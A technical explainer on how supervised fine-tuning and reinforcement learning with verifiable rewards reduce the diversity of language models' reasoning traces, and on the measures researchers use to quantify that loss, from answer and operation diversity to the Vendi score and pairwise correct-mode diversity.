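# Loss of diversity in language models' reasoning traces during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

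## What are reasoning traces, and how does fine-tuning change them?

Large language models usually answer mathematics questions more accurately if they first write out the steps. Developers therefore fine-tune models on worked solutions, or reward them for reaching correct answers, which raises the accuracy of a single answer. The same training often makes a model's responses to a repeated question more alike, with fewer different answers, fewer different calculations and more similar wording. Researchers call this diversity collapse. It affects people who sample many answers and keep the best, and developers who continue training a model on its own output, because both need the samples to differ. Researchers disagree about how large the loss is and whether developers can avoid it.

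### Traces and sampling

A reasoning trace is one complete response, made up of the intermediate steps and the final answer. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence that starts with the question, runs through steps $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(n)}$ and ends in a guess $\hat{y}$. Much of the evidence on diversity comes from GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The dataset's solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each. Another solution might start with 2 × 12 = 24 cookies per batch and then multiply by 4 to get 96, which gives a different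 trace with the same answer. The intermediate steps also improve accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to output only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

A model produces a trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the sampling program draws one, and the model continues from the lengthened text. The probability of a whole trace $r$ for a question $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

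$$\pi_\theta(r \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $r_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. For every question, the model defines a probability distribution over traces, and a model seen this way is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Because the probabilities multiply, small changes to each token's probability can turn a varied set of traces into near-copies. For example, a trace of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each turns up about once in 38,000 samples. If each of those probabilities rises to 0.99, the same trace makes up more than a third of all samples.

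The person running the model can also adjust the variety without changing the weights, by setting the temperature $T$. The sampling program divides the model's raw token scores by $T$ before converting them into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$. These become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. At $T = 0$, the program always picks the more likely token. Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

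Higher temperature lowers the accuracy of individual samples, so the best setting depends on how many samples are drawn. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at $T = 0.2$ with one attempt per problem and at $T = 0.8$ with 100. A comparison of diversity before and after training means little unless it uses the same sampling settings for both measurements, or at least reports how the results vary with the settings.

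### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model questions with example solutions and train it to reproduce the solutions token by token. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, the sum of negative log-probabilities of the example's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

A token that the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gives probability 0.99 adds 0.01. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the example more probable. Training usually passes over the dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

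The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives the example's tokens, so it doesn't distinguish correct alternatives from wrong ones. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of the example's next token takes probability from other tokens, including those that would have begun a different correct solution. For example, a model trained on a solution to the problem about Beth's cookies that starts with "4 × 2" becomes less likely to start with "2 × 12".

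### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning usually follows SFT and trains the model on text it generates itself. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version suited to mathematics and other tasks with checkable results. The model writes a trace, called a rollout in this setting, and a program checks the final answer, usually without checking the reasoning that led to it. The reward is a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

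*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. Both change the weights along the gradient of the log-probability of some text, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be zero or negative.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_\theta}[R(r)]$. A direct calculation would need a sum over every possible trace. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show the standard way round this. From the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ it follows that

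$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

and anyone can estimate an expectation under the model's own distribution by sampling from the model. The resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, draws a trace, looks up its reward and raises the trace's log-probability in proportion.

An example with three possible traces shows how one step works. Traces A and B are correct and have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, while C is wrong and has probability 0.2. As in the simplified setting that Dang and colleagues analyse, each trace has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the program draws A, which earns reward 1, the score of A rises by $\eta(1 - 0.5)$ and the scores of B and C fall by $0.3\eta$ and $0.2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If it draws C, which earns reward 0, no score changes. The table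 uses $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than a realistic step, to make the changes visible.

| Trace | Before | After one REINFORCE step on A | After one GRPO step on A, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| C (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

B loses probability in the REINFORCE step only because the program happened to draw A, even though B is just as correct. Over many draws the program will also draw B, so a single step doesn't show the long-run effect. It does show that an update can move probability between correct traces even when both receive the same reward.

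Single draws also make for noisy updates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the usual remedy: subtract from the reward a baseline, such as an average reward, which reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of the update. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large model to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. For each question the program samples a group of $G$ traces, scores them all, and computes for trace $i$ the advantage

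$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

GRPO weights every token in the trace by this number. Traces that score above the group average become more probable, and the others become less probable. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to limit how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

Suppose the group for the three-trace example is A, A, B, C. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update moves most of the probability that C loses to A, which appeared twice in the group, and leaves B's probability about where it was. If all four traces were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question in that step.

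Many recipes add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and training subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the objective:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}$$

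The KL penalty's effect on diversity is visible once the policy has stopped writing the wrong trace. A policy that always writes A and one that keeps A and B in their original proportion of 5 to 3 both earn an expected reward of 1. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.69 and 0.22 respectively, so the penalty favours keeping both traces. If the reference model's mix were narrow to begin with, the penalty would equally favour keeping it narrow. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, with 64 samples per question. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common with the move to RLVR, and many reasoning recipes turn them off.

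### Success over many samples, and two kinds of coverage

If $p$ is the probability that one sampled trace ends in the correct answer to a question, then $p$ is the model's Pass@1 on that question. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, ten samples give a Pass@10 of about 0.65. A benchmark score is the average of these values over its questions.

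In practice $p$ is unknown, and substituting an estimate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random subset of $k$ samples contains at least one correct one. For a problem the model solves once in 100 samples, this gives a Pass@32 of 0.32, while the plain formula gives 0.28. The difference is largest on hard problems, and it can contribute to small gaps between the numbers that two papers report for similar models.

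A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if someone can identify the correct sample. Unit tests do this for code and proof checkers do it for formal proofs, but word problems have no such tool when the model is in use. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The model solved 82.9% of the problems at least once with 100 samples, and 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a learned scoring model selected one answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

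Brown and colleagues call the share of problems solved by at least one sample "coverage". *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) instead uses "average success rate", because a problem has some probability of being solved after $k$ attempts and is not simply solved or unsolved. A more serious drawback of "coverage" is that it has two meanings. *Problem coverage* is the share of problems solved, as above, while *solution coverage* is the share of a single problem's valid solutions that a model finds. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compute solution coverage on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target, because a program can list every valid solution. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, two solutions are (4 × 7) − (9 − 5) and (4 × 9) − 7 − 5. A model that writes the first one every time has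 perfect problem coverage on this puzzle but has found only one of the listed solutions.

Real models come close to this extreme. *MS-TTRL* (2026) applies test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, to tasks with several valid outcomes. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters answered the problems correctly but produced effectively one outcome for each. Pass@k would show no loss there. The two meanings are also easy to confuse in the literature. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) says that reinforcement learning "expands solution coverage" on programming problems, citing a Pass@256 of about 0.73 after such training and at most 0.59 before it. These scores show a gain in problem coverage, but they don't measure how many different programs the model wrote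 for each problem.

### How researchers noticed the loss

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made the first clear observation of this loss of diversity while working on a verifier, a model that scores candidate solutions so that a program can pick the best one. They needed a generator whose samples included correct solutions to as many problems as possible, so they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM8K for 100 epochs. They tracked its success rate on test problems with a single guess at temperature 0 and with 100 guesses at temperature 0.7. The single-guess rate improved almost throughout training, but the 100-guess rate peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped. Their explanation was that a model trained repeatedly on the same data becomes overconfident and its samples then cover the space of solutions poorly, which is not noticeable when looking at one sample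 at a time. They stopped training their generators after 2 epochs because "the diversity of generated solutions begins to collapse after this point".

They inferred the collapse from the success rates, though, and did not count distinct solutions. In 2025, Dang and colleagues examined the traces themselves, drawing 100 for each GSM8K test question from successive checkpoints (saved copies) of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They compared the traces' final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning, and found that all three grew more alike as SFT went on. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, describes the probability for each test question as converging toward "a single reasoning path and final answer".

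## How are answer, operation and semantic diversity measured?

Dang and colleagues drew 100 traces for each GSM8K test question and measured their diversity in three ways. Answer diversity is the number of different final answers, operation diversity is the number of different sequences of calculations, and semantic diversity is the average distance between the traces as texts. All three are easy to compute, but they depend on the number of samples, the sampling settings and the program that reads the traces, as well as on the model.

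### The three formulas

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the traces sampled for one question and $\hat{y}_i$ the final answer of trace $i$. Answer diversity is the number of different answers divided by the number of traces:

$$D_{\text{ans}} = \frac{|\{\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n\}|}{n}$$

For operation diversity, a program first reduces each trace to its arithmetic. GSM8K suits this because each step of a solution is a basic operation such as 5 + 3 = 8. Trace $r_i$ becomes a list of operations $o(r_i) = [o_1, \dots, o_t]$, and

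$$D_{\text{op}} = \frac{|\{o(r_1), \dots, o(r_n)\}|}{n}$$

Operation diversity treats two traces as the same if they contain the same calculations in the same order, even if their wording differs. If the model calculates correctly and gives the last result as its answer, traces with the same calculations also have the same answer, so operation diversity is at least as high as answer diversity.

Semantic diversity requires an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Dang and colleagues used Stella-400M-v5, from a family of models that *Jasper and Stella* (2024) describes. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dang and colleagues define semantic diversity as the average cosine similarity between traces, which would fall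 as the traces became more varied. Yet they also cite "reduced" semantic diversity as evidence of collapse, so they presumably plotted the reverse. Here semantic diversity means the average cosine distance, which is higher for more varied traces:

$$D_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for trace $i$ and the sum runs over all pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use the same formula. Some versions also compare each trace with itself, which multiplies the result by $(n-1)/n$. That lowers it by 1% with 100 traces but by 20% with five.

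Researchers compute each measure for one question at a time and then average over questions. Pooling traces from different questions would mostly measure how much the questions differ.

### A worked example

A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and 3 boxes of 5 pencils. How many items does it have? The table shows five traces with invented but plausible cosine similarities.

| Trace | Operations | Answer | Sim. to 1 | Sim. to 2 | Sim. to 3 | Sim. to 4 | Sim. to 5 |
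|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×4, 3×5, 12+15 | 27 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3×4, 3×5, 12+15 | 27 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4+5, 3×9 | 27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4+5, 3×9 | 27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3×4, 12+5 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

There are two different answers, 27 and 17, so answer diversity is 2/5 = 0.4. Since 17 is wrong, this value partly reflects an error. There are three different operation sequences, so operation diversity is 3/5 = 0.6. The similarities of the ten pairs add up to 8.4, an average of 0.84, so semantic diversity is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

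Now suppose all five traces are reworded copies of trace 1, with a similarity of 0.95 between every pair. Answer diversity and operation diversity both fall to 1/5 = 0.2, the lowest value possible with five traces. Semantic diversity falls to 0.05. It would reach zero only if the embedding model gave all five traces the same vector, as it would if their texts were identical.

The scales of the measures are therefore not comparable. An operation diversity of 0.6 means three different operation sequences in five traces, but a semantic diversity of 0.16 does not mean that 16% of the traces are distinct. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) multiplies the average cosine distance by 100 for its plots and warns that the result is not a percentage of distinct reasoning strategies.

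### The number of samples and the sampling settings

Answer and operation diversity can't fall below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of traces per question. With 100 traces per GSM8K question, the minimum is 0.01. Dang and colleagues drew only 40 traces per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition with harder problems, so the minimum there is 0.025.

Sample size matters well above the floor too. Suppose a policy writes three operation sequences with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected number of different sequences in $n$ samples is $\sum_j \left(1 - (1-p_j)^n\right)$, which gives these values:

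| Traces sampled | Expected different sequences | Expected operation diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 2.81 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.03 |

The policy is the same in every row. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, prove the general result that if a model can produce only a limited number of different meanings, the fraction of distinct meanings in a sample shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. An average over pairs approaches a constant instead. For the policy above, the probability that two random traces have different operation sequences is $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$, so the expected share of differing pairs is also 0.54 for any sample size.

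Shypula and colleagues had this problem when they analyzed only programs that ran without errors, because some models produced more of these than others. Computing operation diversity on correct traces only would cause the same problem. If one checkpoint solves a question in 16 of 100 traces and a later one in all 100, the measure could fall from 0.18 to 0.03 even if the mix of correct solutions stayed the same. Dang and colleagues avoided this by using all 100 traces, both correct and incorrect.

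The sampling settings affect all three measures. By default, Dang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8, with a top-k limit of 50 and a top-p threshold of 0.9. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Together these settings can exclude fairly likely tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.86 and an alternative 0.14. A temperature of 0.8 changes these to 0.91 and 0.09. The first token alone now passes the 0.9 threshold, so the alternative is never sampled. A small increase in one token's probability during training can therefore remove all variation at that position in the sampled traces.

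Dang and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 and found that higher temperatures increased both diversity and the chance of sampling an outlier answer. An outlier sampled once adds $1/n$ to answer diversity, as much as an answer sampled 30 times.

### Extracting answers and operations

The counts also depend on which items the program treats as the same. It might count "27", "27.0" and "27 items" as one answer or as three. For operations, the order of the terms matters. If trace 2 in the worked example read 5×3, 4×3, 15+12, a program that compares the lists literally would count four sequences instead of three, and operation diversity would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

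Sorting the numbers within each operation would make 4×3 match 3×4, but it wouldn't account for the order of the steps. A more thorough method combines the steps into one expression, here (3×4) + (3×5), and puts it into a standard form. In their study of Countdown puzzles, Zhou and Li merge expressions that differ only in the order or grouping of additions or of multiplications. This rule would treat the reordered trace 2 as a copy of trace 1, but would separate both from 3 × (4+5), which reaches 27 by a different calculation. Dang and colleagues say they extracted the operations by code, but don't explain how they treated reordered ones.

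They also don't say how they handled traces that the code couldn't read. Suppose 90 of 100 traces yield ten different sequences and the other ten can't be parsed. Operation diversity is 0.11 if the researcher drops the ten failures or counts them all as one extra sequence, but 0.20 if the program extracts a different fragment from each. Early checkpoints may well follow the expected format less consistently than late ones, so some of the measured decline could reflect more consistent formatting. Shypula et al. and Karouzos et al. exclude programs that don't parse when they compare program structure.

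Longer traces also tend to have higher operation diversity, because they have more places to differ. If two traces agree at each step with probability 0.9, they agree on all steps 73% of the time when there are three steps, but only 35% of the time when there are ten. Adding a redundant check such as 27 − 15 = 12 is enough to create a new sequence. Dang and colleagues' measures don't correct for length. Karouzos and colleagues correct for it in a measure of wording, where they divide the number of different short word sequences by the number expected in random text of the same length.

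### Effective numbers and the Vendi score

Answer and operation diversity weight each distinct answer or operation sequence equally, however rare it is. Suppose one set of 100 traces contains four operation sequences 25 times each, and another contains one sequence 97 times and three others once each. Operation diversity is 0.04 for both sets, although the second consists almost entirely of one solution. This is a serious weakness for studying collapse, because probability can concentrate on one trace long before the alternatives disappear from a sample of 100.

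Entropy takes the shares into account. If $p_j$ is the share of traces with sequence $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

and $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of sequences, meaning the number of equally common sequences that would have the same entropy. It is 4 for the first set and 1.18 for the second. For the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it is 2.45, and an estimate from samples approaches that value as the number of traces grows.

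Ecologists use a whole family of such numbers, called Hill numbers, to describe how many species a habitat contains:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A higher $q$ gives less weight to rare items. At $q = 0$ the formula gives the number of distinct items, and as $q$ approaches 1 it gives $\exp(H)$. For the set dominated by one sequence, the values at $q = 0$, 1 and 2 are 4, 1.18 and 1.06.

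Hill numbers need categories, and they treat any two categories as completely different. The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, uses similarities instead. A researcher computes the similarity of every pair of traces, puts the results in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. These measure how much of the sample lies along each of $n$ independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

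$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all traces are identical and $n$ if every pair has a similarity of zero. If the similarity is 1 for traces with the same operation sequence and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares and the score equals $\exp(H)$. With this similarity, the five traces about pens and pencils score 2.87. With the similarities in the table, they score only 1.66, because even traces with different calculations have similarities of at least 0.75. The five reworded copies score 1.25. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the same construction to the other Hill numbers.

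Average distance, by contrast, becomes less sensitive as variety increases. If a sample consists of ten equal-sized groups, with identical traces within each group and zero similarity between groups, the average distance is about 0.90. With 20 groups it rises only to about 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. Friedman and Dieng compared models that generate molecules and found that one ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by Vendi score, because its output contained several clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

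*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) applies the score to reasoning traces, one question at a time. Karouzos and colleagues report it for fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, an open model, which scored only about 1.3 out of a possible 16 on GSM8K. For versions that reason before answering, they removed the reasoning before scoring, so the score measures the diversity of the final responses, not the traces. They note that the score and the average distance are calculated from the same similarities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

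### The choice of embedding model

Semantic diversity and the Vendi score both depend on how finely the embedding model separates texts. Friedman and Dieng warn that a similarity function can be so sensitive that every sample looks diverse, or so insensitive that none does. *Jasper and Stella* evaluates its models on tasks such as classifying bank customers' queries and grouping Stack Exchange questions, which mostly require recognising a text's topic. All solutions to one word problem share a topic, so their similarities are likely to be high throughout, and the differences that matter may be small. Dang and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues, *Know Thy Reasoner* and *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* each use a different embedding model, so their values can't be compared across papers.

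Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of such measures so far in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They compared 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that varied in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or in how different the topics were. A good measure had to rank the sets in the right order. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three tests, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy had the highest average rank correlation with the true order, at 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. The results for average pairwise distance also depended on the embedding model: with one model it was weak at detecting both the number of topics and the evenness of the spread, and with another it was strong on evenness but still weak on the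 number of topics.

These results give some reason to prefer the Vendi score to the average distance that Dang and colleagues used. However, Su and colleagues compared single sentences on at least ten different topics, while a set of reasoning traces consists of multi-step texts about one problem. It is unclear whether their ranking of the measures would hold for longer texts.

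## Do these measures detect different ways of solving a problem?

Each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, so a model that solves it every time has the lowest possible answer diversity, $1/n$. Answer diversity must fall as accuracy nears 100%, whether or not the model still uses several methods. Operation and semantic diversity tend to fall too, because wrong traces often contain unusual calculations and wording. A lower value on any of these measures can mean the model has lost ways of solving the problem, or only that it makes fewer mistakes.

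### Fewer errors and less diversity

Suppose a model writes 100 traces for one question at each of two checkpoints. At both checkpoints, half of the correct traces use one sequence of operations and half use another.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 40 | 96 |
| Different wrong answers | 25 | 3 |
| Different operation sequences in wrong traces | 30 | 4 |
| Answer diversity | 0.26 | 0.04 |
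| Operation diversity | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Chance that two correct traces use different sequences | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Answer and operation diversity both fall by more than 80%, even though the mix of correct solutions stays the same. Dang and colleagues computed their measures over all 100 traces, so their curves combine the effect of fewer errors with any reduction in the variety of correct solutions. Fewer errors can't explain everything they observed, because Pass@k also fell during SFT, so correct traces must have become rarer on some questions. But this doesn't show whether the model used fewer methods on the questions it could solve.

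Accounting for quality can reverse a comparison of diversity. Shypula and colleagues had models write stories and used a language model to rate how much the stories for each prompt differed. The base Llama 3.1 8B model scored 70 out of 100, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 24. When they weighted the differences by story quality, the base model scored 10 and the trained one 18. Among valid programs, though, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of Olmo 3's diversity loss due to fewer errors depends heavily on the task.

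Comparing only correct traces removes the confound for a given question. Let $P$ be the probability that a trace is correct and $q_c$ the share of correct traces that use method $c$. If training replaces errors with correct traces in the existing proportions, $P$ rises but every $q_c$ stays the same, and so does any measure that depends only on the $q_c$. All correct traces have the same answer, so researchers need something other than answer diversity to tell one correct solution from another.

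### Pairwise correct-mode diversity

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, do this with ModeBench, a collection of puzzles that each have several solutions. A program checks whether an output is correct and assigns it to a solution mode, a class of correct outputs that the program counts as the same solution. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two randomly drawn correct outputs belong to different modes:

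$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

If two modes each make up half of the correct outputs, PCMD is $1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5$. It falls to 0.18 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if only one mode remains. The effective number of modes is $1/(1 - \text{PCMD})$, the Hill number for $q = 2$. It is 2 for the even split and 1.22 for the 0.9/0.1 split.

A simpler measure is the number of different correct solutions in $K$ samples. If a sample is correct with probability $P$, and a correct sample is solution $c$ with probability $q_c$, the expected number is $\sum_c \left[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\right]$, so this measure also depends on accuracy.

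Suppose a model is correct 20% of the time and its correct outputs are split evenly between two modes. Eight samples then contain 1.14 different correct solutions on average. After training, the model is correct 90% of the time, with 90% of its correct outputs in one mode and 10% in the other. The expected number of different correct solutions in eight samples rises to 1.53, although PCMD drops from 0.5 to 0.18. This count is still useful to someone who wants as many different correct solutions as possible from eight samples, but it doesn't measure how evenly the model's correct outputs are divided between the modes.

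To estimate PCMD, d'Aliberti and colleagues count the pairs of correct outputs that share a mode. With $n_c$ outputs in mode $c$ and $n_+$ correct outputs in total, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{n_+(n_+ - 1)}$$

For eight correct outputs, six in one mode and two in another, this gives 0.43. Including pairs of an output with itself would lower the result to 0.38.

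The estimate needs at least two correct outputs, so the average excludes questions that the model almost never solves. As training makes more questions solvable, the average covers a different set of questions, so accuracy can again affect the comparison. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge this and require at least 20 usable questions for each model in a comparison. Using only questions that both models solve often enough would fix the problem, but would shift the results towards easier questions.

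PCMD separates accuracy from variety well. On the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench, leading commercial models were correct 99% of the time but had an average PCMD of only 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters reached 0.57 but was far less accurate. PCMD also usually fell during RLVR.

The definition of a mode depends on the puzzle, however. In Countdown, two expressions belong to the same mode if they differ only in the order of terms. In graph colouring, each valid colouring is a mode. One programming task asks for a function that returns, for each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. Each of the 32 valid combinations of outputs is a mode. Two functions with quite different logic therefore count as the same mode if they return the same four numbers, and changing the output for 18 from 2 to 3 is enough to create a new mode. The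 prompts also ask for the final output without an explanation, so the scores measure variety in solutions, not in reasoning traces.

### Approach-level diversity

No program can reliably recognise the strategy in a written solution to a mathematics problem. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) started from human judgement instead. They define approach-level diversity as variation in strategy among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry).

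One of their problems gives a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15 and asks for the length of CD, the bisector of the angle at C. A Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters wrote six correct solutions in 32 attempts. All six work out that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. Three of the four that use the formula first check that the triangle has a right angle, which adds operations but doesn't change the approach. Two of the six put the right angle at the wrong corner but still count as correct because grading covers only the final answer.

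To establish a human reference, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach, with two annotators per pair. The two agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so people often disagree about what counts as a different approach. The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves.

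They then used GPT-5.2 as a judge to group correct solutions by approach. They instructed it to merge solutions when the difference was unclear, because earlier prompts had led to splits over notation and extra checking steps. The judge matched the human reference on 85% of the pairs. It matched on 62 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed, but on only six of the 16 disputed pairs, which the researchers had decided. It is therefore reliable on clear cases but of little help on borderline ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 85%, with more errors on the clear pairs and fewer on the disputed ones.

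### How well earlier measures track approaches

Lee and colleagues found two reasons why text-based measures are poor at detecting differences in approach. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of material, such as the restated conditions and the opening steps in the triangle example. This overlap was 61% of words on the median problem, and both word-pair distance and embedding distance were much worse at separating approaches on problems with more overlap. Second, the measures are sensitive to rewording. When the researchers made small changes to the wording or notation of solutions, pairs with the same approach ended up further apart than original pairs with different approaches.

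They next tested five measures on pairs of sets, each containing four correct solutions. One set in each pair covered one more approach than the other, and a good measure had to score that set higher. Two of the measures compare short word sequences, one compares embeddings, and one counts distinct equations. The fifth, Reasoning Path Divergence, uses a language model to split each solution into steps and then compares the embeddings of the steps. All five did reasonably well at telling one approach from two, but their accuracy was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing when they had to tell two approaches from three, or three from four.

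In a separate test on single pairs of solutions, embedding distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models that generated the solutions. Word-pair distance was the best for two of them, and the more elaborate Reasoning Path Divergence did no better. Four other embedding models, including two designed for code, also did poorly on the finer comparisons. Semantic diversity can therefore show that a model has gone from several approaches to one, but it is poor evidence about smaller losses of diversity.

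### Training with a diversity reward

Poor measures of diversity cause more problems when developers use them as training rewards. Lee and colleagues tested two methods that reward a model for varied rollouts as well as correct answers. DQO rewards distance between the rollouts' embeddings. DIVER gives a bonus to correct rollouts that differ from the others in the group in their text or equations. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH for 100 steps.

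They measured the result as Cov@16, the expected number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions. If the judge sorts $M$ correct solutions into groups of sizes $n_i$, the estimate is

$$\text{Cov@}16 = \sum_i \left[1 - \binom{M - n_i}{16} \Big/ \binom{M}{16}\right]$$

Rare approaches have a large effect on Cov@16. If 60 of 64 correct solutions share one approach and the other four share another, Cov@16 is 1.69, while PCMD is only 0.12.

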